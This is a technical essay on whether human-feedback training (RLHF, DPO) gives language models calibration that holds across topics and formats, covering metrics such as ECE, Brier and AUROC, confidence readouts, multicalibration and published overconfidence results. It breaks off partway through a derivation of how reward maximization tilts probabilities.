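# Does training on human feedback give language models calibration that transfers across contexts?

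## How a model's confidence is measured and what human feedback trains

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers ten trivia questions with 70% confidence in each answer. It is calibrated on those questions if seven answers are right, overconfident if four are right, and underconfident if all ten are right.

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers disagree about how this affects calibration, and about whether a model's calibration near its training data (local calibration) extends to other topics and settings (global calibration). Developers publish little that would help settle these questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM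 Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found scores on dozens of benchmarks for each family but no calibration figures.

### Three scores for a set of answers

The standard definition comes from work on image and text classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

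$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Among all the answers at confidence $p$, a share $p$ should be right. This is a property of a set of answers. One answer at 70% that turns out wrong is almost no evidence of anything.

Real models answer with many different levels of confidence, so researchers need a way to combine the calibration errors across levels. For example, a model might answer ten questions at 90% confidence and get seven right, and answer another ten at 60% confidence and get five right.

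Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. The example has two bins with gaps of 0.2 and 0.1, each containing half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, which varies between papers. ECE also ignores the sign of the gap, so a model that is overconfident by 0.15 gets the same score as one that is underconfident by 0.15.

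The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The score for the twenty answers is 0.255. Lower is better, and a model that assigns 50% to every answer scores exactly 0.25, slightly better than this one.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones:

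$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} > \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)$$

for a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting as half. The example has 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35 of them and ties in 46, so AUROC is 58/96, or about 0.60. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

Now keep the twenty answers fixed and change only the confidence:

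| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for ten answers (7 right), 60% for ten (5 right) | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 70% and 50% for the same two groups | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| 60% for all twenty | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The model in the bottom row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones because it reflects only the model's overall accuracy. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a similar example of a weather forecast for Seattle on July 4 that repeats the historical record for that date. Such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often too vague to be very useful.

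The top two rows show the opposite case, in which the ranking is identical and only the confidence values differ. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar case in a real forecasting model. It compares the probability that the model writes down with an estimate that a small classifier makes from the model's internal state. The two rank the answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the written probabilities have an ECE of 0.093, against 0.044 for the classifier. AUROC alone would not reveal this difference. When the model wrote 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it wrote 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

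### Four readouts of one model

That comparison raises a problem for chatbots that image classifiers mostly do not have. A classifier chooses from a fixed list and gives each item a probability. A chatbot writes text, and its confidence can be measured in at least four ways, called readouts here. The question "Who was the first president of the United States?", the running example in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), illustrates them.

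A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt lists lettered options and George Washington is (B), the model's confidence in that answer can be measured as the probability it assigns to "(B)". Kadavath and colleagues found these letter probabilities well calibrated across a wide range of multiple-choice tests, in a 52-billion-parameter model with no training on human preferences. When there are no options, researchers multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, usually with a correction for length. They can also show the model its own proposed answer and measure the probability that it replies "True". All three measures are called answer probabilities.

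Or one can simply ask. The prompt requests a guess and a number between 0 and 1, and the readout is the stated number.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by how often its answers agree, without access to its probabilities and without asking it to state a number. They ask the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in the model's output, and count how often each answer appears. If eight replies are "George Washington" and two are "John Adams", the confidence in "George Washington" is 0.8. Replies that differ only in wording have to count as the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to group such replies, and gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris" as answers to a question about the capital of France.

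A trained probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations and outputs a probability that the model is right. Researchers fit it on questions where they already know whether the model succeeded. In a related method, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained an added output, along with the rest of the model, to predict the share that would be right. It reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. This training used the correctness of the answers and no human preferences.

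These four numbers need not agree, because they measure different things. An answer probability is the probability of particular words, so a model that is certain the answer is Washington may still look unsure because it splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Agreement among samples measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten scores 1.0. A stated number is generated text, and it can differ from the probabilities the model samples from. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time repeats the figure correctly when asked, but samples its own coin flips from probabilities that do not match 0.7.

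Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their stated confidence is close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while probes on the same questions reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. The best method also varies by model. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares methods for three models on seven datasets, stated confidence did best for gpt-oss-20b, and probes were generally best for the other two.

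Even a single readout changes with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question sets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and computed the answer's token probability twice, first after the bare question and then after the prompt that had produced the answer. The average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of the answers changed too. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change of prompt reversed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower ECE. The average ECE of the token probabilities barely changed (0.309 and 0.308), because they went from underconfident in most combinations to overconfident in all of them.

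So a finding that some training step damaged calibration is a finding about one readout under one prompt, until someone checks the others.

### What each stage of training rewards

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This matters for calibration because log loss is a proper scoring rule.

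A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what then happens. Gneiting and Raftery write $S(P,Q)$ for the score a forecaster can expect from stating $P$ when the outcomes really follow $Q$. With higher scores counting as better, the rule is proper if

$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. Under such a rule no forecaster can gain by shading the truth. Say that an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% gives an expected log loss of 0.61. Stating 90% gives 0.76 and stating 99% gives 1.39, because the rare confident miss costs so much. The Brier score is strictly proper too. Plenty of reasonable-looking rules are not. If the reward is just the probability placed on whatever happens, then stating 70% earns 0.58 on average and stating 100% earns 0.70, so the rule pays for exaggeration.

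Log loss therefore pushes a model toward accurate token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this should often carry over to whole answers. If a pretrained model gives its top answer 70% of its probability on some class of questions but is right on only 60% of them, shifting a little probability away from that answer would lower its log loss, and pretraining ought to find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement is left. They assume that pretraining finds all of these improvements, and their experiments with pretrained models support the assumption. Even so, training with a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier with log loss, its error on new images fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss on those images rose because the network became overconfident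 as it gained accuracy.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well answer a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT and became the template for later work. About 40 contractors wrote example replies, and the SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the target is now one person's reply. A contractor who knows who the first president was gives the name without hedging, and the model learns to answer without hedging, whether or not it has learned the fact.

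Next comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine whole answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. A second language model learns to give every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$, such that

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, a rater should pick it about 73% of the time. The reward model is also fitted with log loss, so RLHF does include a proper scoring rule. But that rule trains the reward model to estimate how likely a rater is to prefer an answer, which is different from how likely the answer is to be true.

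Reinforcement learning then adjusts the SFT model to earn high rewards. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, slightly simplified, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr).$$

The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model it started from. The first term is the average reward of the answers $\pi$ generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$. This is the average, over the answers $\pi$ generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its starting probability. An answer whose probability has doubled counts as 0.69 in that average. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer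 the model stays to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the less it can change to increase reward. The exact optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward is normally given for the response as a whole. A sentence that expresses doubt where it is warranted therefore gets no separate credit. The objective also no longer includes log loss on ordinary text. InstructGPT is a partial exception, because Ouyang and colleagues mixed some pretraining updates back in to limit declines in performance on standard language benchmarks.

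Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, is a relative of RLHF that comes up often in the calibration literature. It uses the same human comparisons and has the same objective as RLHF, but it directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. The reward at this stage depends on correctness rather than human preference.

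Developers often use these methods in sequence. The Tülu 3 models, for example, went through preference tuning and then RLVR. It is hard to tell which stage changed the calibration of a finished model trained this way.

Human feedback contains very little about confidence. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and gave yes-or-no marks for problems such as hallucination, ignored instructions, violent content and harmful advice, but they did not rate confidence. When labeling the training data, they were also told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness.

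Comparisons are an awkward way to teach calibration anyway. A rater might have to choose between "George Washington" and "Probably George Washington, I'd say 70%". Whether 70% is right depends on all the other answers the model gives at 70%, and the rater sees none of those. Many comparisons together could still teach calibration, but raters would have to know which answers are right. They would also have to balance their preference for confidence in right answers against their preference for doubt in wrong ones as a proper scoring rule does, which nobody instructed them to do.

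Yet hedging did change in InstructGPT. On a test of common misconceptions, with a prompt that told the model to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, the RLHF models tended to avoid false statements, and did so better than the original GPT-3. The same models sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Preference training evidently changes how sure a model sounds, but it is unclear how pairwise choices could teach it that 70% confidence should mean being right seven times out of ten.

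## What would make calibration local or global

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a model can be well calibrated on one set and badly miscalibrated on another. We therefore have to decide how to group the questions before we can ask whether trained calibration transfers.

### Two contexts with the same confidence

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem. A model answers equal numbers of two kinds of question and states 80% confidence every time. It is right on 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its pooled ECE is zero. But its confidence is 15 points too low on the first kind and 15 points too high on the second, so the model is overconfident for a user who asks only the second kind.

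Call each kind of question a context, meaning a set of questions that share a topic, difficulty, answer format and conversational setting. A model is calibrated within a context $c$ if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = q,\; C = c) = q \quad \text{for every } q.$$

This is the standard definition, applied only to the answers in $c$. Pooled calibration applies it to the answers from all contexts together, and most papers measure this when they report one ECE for a whole benchmark. Local calibration holds in contexts close to the training data and fails in others. Global calibration holds separately in each context in a stated range, including some absent from training.

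Pooling contexts can hide calibration errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the example. With the same confidence bins throughout, the pooled ECE is never larger than the average of the separate contexts' ECEs, weighted by context size.

The pooled figure also depends on the mix of questions. If nine in ten questions came from the harder context, accuracy would fall to 68% and the same model would be overconfident by 12 points. Even when the mix stays fixed, the hidden error worsens the model's Brier score. A model that stated 95% in the easier context and 65% in the harder one would have the same pooled ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.138 instead of 0.160.

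### How fine the division can get

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a more realistic pair of contexts: US state capitals and academic citations for theorems in functional analysis. A confidence score that is perfectly calibrated overall could still be too low for the capitals and too high for the citations.

The stricter demand is called multicalibration in statistics. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They worried that a lender's predictions could be right on average for a disadvantaged community and still badly underrate its creditworthy members. A predictor is multicalibrated with respect to a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated on each of them. The groups can overlap, so one question can count as medical, difficult and multiple-choice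 at the same time.

Researchers can calibrate a finished language model within each group without retraining it. A typical procedure finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, replaces that confidence with the accuracy observed on labeled examples from that group at that level, and repeats until the error in every group is below a tolerance. The labels record whether answers were right, so the procedure doesn't use human preferences.

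Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, applied such a procedure to confidence scores for answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model, and found that correcting by topic left large errors within topics. Among computer-security answers with corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence (76.1%) closely matched accuracy (74.7%). However, accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets, compared with correcting by topic alone.

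A model that looks calibrated in one context may be miscalibrated in smaller contexts within it, and there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing them. If each question is its own context, only a predictor that gives the true probability for every question is calibrated in all of them.

### The test made of confident errors

Someone can also construct a test that any fallible model must fail. The argument appears in the discussion under *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It applies to any agent that assigns probabilities and doesn't know everything. The tester collects the false statements in which the agent has more than 50% confidence and pairs each one with its negation to make a two-option quiz. The agent picks the false statement every time with more than 50% confidence, so it scores zero.

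Even a well-calibrated agent will look overconfident on a quiz made up of questions it got wrong. If it is right on exactly 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, it is wrong on the other 20%, and those are the questions that go into the quiz. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) makes the same argument about people and adds that a person will always look underconfident on the questions they got right.

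So a claim that a system is calibrated has to specify which questions it covers. The LessWrong argument, made in reply to a commenter who had pointed out that GPT-4 was well calibrated before RLHF, was that worse calibration on one test after RLHF doesn't imply worse calibration on other questions. That seems right, and good results on one test don't imply good calibration on other questions either.

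The argument makes global calibration impossible only if "global" means calibrated on every possible set of questions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a good example of why nobody should require that. An algorithm forecasts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% for each of ten days in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast was far too high for the first city's two dry days, but nobody could have told those days apart from the others beforehand. They conclude that a predictor should be calibrated on groups that someone could have identified from the data at hand. Questions about functional analysis are such a group, but questions the model gets wrong are not.

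The LessWrong post includes a borderline case. It tested GPT-4 on which of two American cities had the larger population, using cities close together in the ranking. GPT-4's average confidence was 73.3%, and it got 18 of 34 pairs right, or 52.9%. The test was deliberately hard, but the post selected pairs by population and not by GPT-4's mistakes, and a model with rough population estimates could use their closeness to lower its confidence. I would therefore count this as a real failure in a legitimate context, although 34 questions is a very small sample.

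Dorst gives another way that justified confidence can look miscalibrated. An urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. If someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times, the right confidence in heads beforehand is 60% for each toss, yet either all ten tosses will land heads or none will. A set of fifty questions that all depend on one date has the same problem, so each context needs many independent questions. Even with 100 independent questions answered at 80% confidence, chance typically moves the accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

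Anyone who claims that a model is globally calibrated should therefore list the contexts the claim covers, define them without reference to the model's errors, and say which ones were missing from training. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that a model's stated confidence is calibrated on multiple-choice questions in each of twelve school subjects. A claim of global calibration with no specified range is already refuted, because the model is miscalibrated on a quiz made up of its confident errors.

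### What can change from one context to another

Researchers most often study changes of topic, but context can also change in several other ways, including language, which benchmarks in English don't test. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured calibration in eight model families and more than 100 languages. It reports that LLaMA3, a model trained mostly for English, was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them.

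Difficulty varies within a topic as well as between topics. How questions are selected also matters, beyond its effect on difficulty. Juslin, Winman and Olsson reviewed studies of people answering two-option general-knowledge questions and found a difference in calibration between representative and specially selected samples that difficulty could not explain.

A model that guesses at random will be right about 50% of the time on true-or-false questions and 25% of the time on questions with four options. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on both formats. Ten of the eleven were overconfident on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false trivia questions, and ten were underconfident on SciQ, a set of science trivia questions with four options. This difference can't be attributed to format alone, because the SciQ questions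 were also easier for the models.

It also matters whose answer the model is judging. Kim and Kang gave models answers from outside and asked only for the probability that each was correct. The models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for a model's own wrong answers. It also changed with the spelling of a correct answer. So a model could be calibrated about its own answers and still judge a user's answers poorly.

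The last change is to the readout or the prompt around it. In Kim and Kang, the prompt change that raised token probabilities also improved the ranking in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the improvement came from the prompt's instruction, and very little from where the answer began.

Real transfers usually change several of these at once. Moving a model from multiple-choice science questions to conversational medical advice changes the topic, the format and probably the difficulty. If the model's calibration then fails, the failure alone doesn't show which change caused it.

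### The ranking can transfer when the level does not

Two things could carry over to a new context: the ranking of answers, which AUROC measures, and the level of confidence, which ECE measures.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% and ten at 50% in every context it meets. It is perfectly calibrated near its training data, and then two different things might happen elsewhere:

| Context | Right at 90% | Right at 50% | ECE | AUROC |
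| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near the training data | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.74 |
| New context where the level fails | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| New context where the ranking fails | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

ECE is 0.20 in both new contexts, but the two failures need very different corrections. If only the level is wrong, subtracting 20 points from every confidence fixes it, and a modest number of labeled questions would be enough to find that correction. When the ranking fails, confidence carries no information about which answers are right, so the best available correction is to report 70% for every answer. AUROC depends only on order, so no correction that preserves the order can raise it.

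Reporting only ECE would make both look like calibration that failed to transfer, even though a model of the first sort has learned something that holds beyond its training data.

AUROC also has to be computed within each context. If the earlier model, with accuracies of 95% and 65% in its two contexts, assigns every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy in that context, its pooled AUROC is 0.73. That score is above 0.50 only because confidence is higher in the easier context. Within each context, every answer has the same confidence, so confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones and AUROC is 0.50.

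### When only the accuracy changes

ECE and the Brier score both depend on how often a model is right, quite apart from how it assigns confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If its accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q).$$

Suppose two models state 90% confidence on every question, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33. The first looks much better calibrated, although both models state the same confidence on every question.

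The same thing happens with less extreme models. Let $\mu_1$ be the average confidence on right answers and $\mu_0$ the average on wrong ones, and suppose that two models share the same spread of confidence on each. If both are overconfident in every bin, Yang and colleagues prove that their ECEs differ by

$$\text{ECE}_A - \text{ECE}_B = (a_B - a_A)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0).$$

If two models both average 90% confidence on right answers and 80% on wrong ones, a model that is 20 points more accurate has an ECE 18 points lower. Their AUROC would be the same, because it does not depend on the share of answers that are right.

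Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones from the same family, and models in thinking mode with the same models in non-thinking or low-effort mode. None of these pairs isolates the effect of human feedback. On five question sets, they measured confidence in three ways: stated confidence, the probability of replying "True" to a proposed answer, and agreement among samples. The more accurate model in a pair tended to have the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Across 40 combinations of model pair and question set, the differences in accuracy and in ECE had a correlation of −0.67.

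They then controlled for accuracy in three ways. One comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another keeps all the questions but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its share of right answers matches the other model's. In the third, both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains one from each model.

In comparisons of small and large models, up to 53% of the rankings reversed, depending on the readout and the type of control. In comparisons of thinking and non-thinking modes, up to 65% reversed. Only 28% of 120 comparisons by expected calibration error (ECE) kept the same winner under all three controls. Reversals were much more common when the accuracy gap exceeded 10 points.

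This is strong evidence that raw ECE is a poor way to rank models of different ability, but weaker evidence about which model is better calibrated, because the reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that gives half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 70% has an accuracy of 80%. Matching it to a model with 60% accuracy means giving each right answer a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 2. The reweighted accuracy is then 77% in the upper bin and 47% in the lower one, which gives an ECE of 0.19.

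The method assumes that confidence on right answers, and on wrong answers, would stay the same if accuracy changed. A calibrated model would break that assumption by becoming less confident on harder questions. Keeping only the questions with shared outcomes carries a similar risk, because it selects questions by whether the models got them right, as the quiz of confident errors does. Yang and colleagues recommend reading the three comparisons together, as diagnostics.

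The same problem arises when comparing two contexts instead of two models. Suppose that after some training step a model states 80% confidence in every answer. On questions like those in training, it is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. On harder questions, it is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.20. Its stated confidence misleads users on the harder questions, but it never learned to tell which answers were likely to be right, so it had no such skill to lose. A researcher who looked only at ECE might report that the model had learned calibration that failed to transfer. Reporting accuracy and AUROC alongside ECE for each context would expose this error, and any new experiment on transfer would need to control for accuracy.

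### Confidence that responds too little to difficulty

Something close to this happens in real models. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That 9-point gap is an average over errors in both directions. The results for two of OpenAI's models, the chat model GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, show how much it conceals:

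| Question set | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy | o3 confidence | o3 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 93% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 79% | 93% | 76% | 98% |
| Logic problems (LSAT) | 86% | 36% | 82% | 97% |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 76% | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| Guessing age at death (LifeEval) | 60% | 55% | 54% | 54% |

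GPT-4o was underconfident by 14 points on the reading questions and overconfident by 50 on the logic problems. On the logic problems the two models stated almost the same confidence, and o3 was right nearly three times as often. (Only 86 of these problems survived data cleaning, but a gap of 60 points is far too large to be noise.)

People also show this pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. They are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Part of the effect can be an artifact. A model that is right 98% of the time has almost no room to be overconfident, and if researchers define "hard" questions as the ones a model got wrong, some overconfidence on them is guaranteed. Juslin and colleagues argue that researchers paid too little attention to such artifacts in the human data.

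Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without this problem. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability for each guess, so a question's difficulty does not depend on any model's performance. With a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by only 46 percentage points while the true probability rose by 82.

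Overconfidence grew with difficulty much more slowly in the models sold as reasoning models than in the chat models. Michael and colleagues measured this growth on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed as difficulty increased.

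Some of the reasoning models had probably memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. Two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, still had hundreds of answers with no such signs, and on those answers they scored 0.18 and 0.26. The three chat models with the most such answers scored between 0.60 and 0.99. So the advantage appears real, at least for those two reasoning models.

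Michael and colleagues suggest that RLHF may add to overconfidence if people prefer answers that sound sure. They could not test this because they studied eleven finished models but no versions of them from before RLHF.

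## The view that preference training rewards confidence, not calibration

If people prefer answers that sound sure, training on their preferences should make a model sound sure whether or not it is right. A stronger version of this view is that a chatbot's calibration comes entirely from pretraining and preference training can only damage it. In that case, preference training would produce no calibration that could transfer to other contexts.

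### Why base models are calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should leave a base model calibrated because it finds every easy adjustment that would lower log loss. But adjusting confidence in a whole answer is harder than it sounds, because a language model writes one token at a time. To shift probability away from its most likely answer whenever its confidence is 70%, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has written any answer. It therefore needs an estimate, from the question alone, of how often it will give each answer, though this doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

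Nakkiran and colleagues predict that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. They expect calibration to fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance. They also have no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because these methods do not minimize log loss on text.

They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured agreement among 50 samples for each question. The questions came from two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions.

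Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every evaluation, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The same model was often calibrated on trivia and on math separately, so the result isn't just overconfidence on one subject cancelling out underconfidence on another. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that log loss penalizes miscalibration even on a single kind of question, provided the model can recognize that kind. They expect exceptions on questions unlike the pretraining data, such as those in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Within those limits, a base model's calibration holds fairly well across different kinds of questions, so preference training could damage something valuable.

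Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on math. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the 50 replies. These models had no preference training, so RLHF can't be the only cause of miscalibration in chatbots that reason before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism itself. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration error was high where the add-on predicted badly, mostly in step-by-step reasoning. This is good support for the theory, although it comes from one model family and one question set.

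Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. They had been trained with various mixtures of methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "RL instruction-tuning", but their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures".

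Among three models built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were better calibrated than a version with SFT followed by DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this difference because pretraining and SFT both use log loss and DPO does not. But Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory does not rule out calibration after preference tuning.

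### What maximizing reward does to probabilities

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

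Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting that into the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the exact optimum. With two possible answers, A and B, it satisfies

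$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}.$$

In other words, training adds the reward gap, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds.

Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting, and Nakkiran and colleagues use it to describe adjustments to a base model. The base model is calibrated because no tilt based on its confidence would lower log loss. RLHF then applies a tilt that raises reward. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the questions where its top answer has a probability of 70%. If training raises that probability to 90% without changing the top answers, the model is still right on 70% of them but overconfident by 20 percentage points. The model could remain calibrated only if the reward carried new information about which answers are right, so that accuracy rose along with confidence.

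The size of the damage to calibration depends on how the reward relates to the starting probabilities. The following illustrations use hypothetical numbers and assume two possible answers, a calibrated starting model, and training that reaches the exact optimum.

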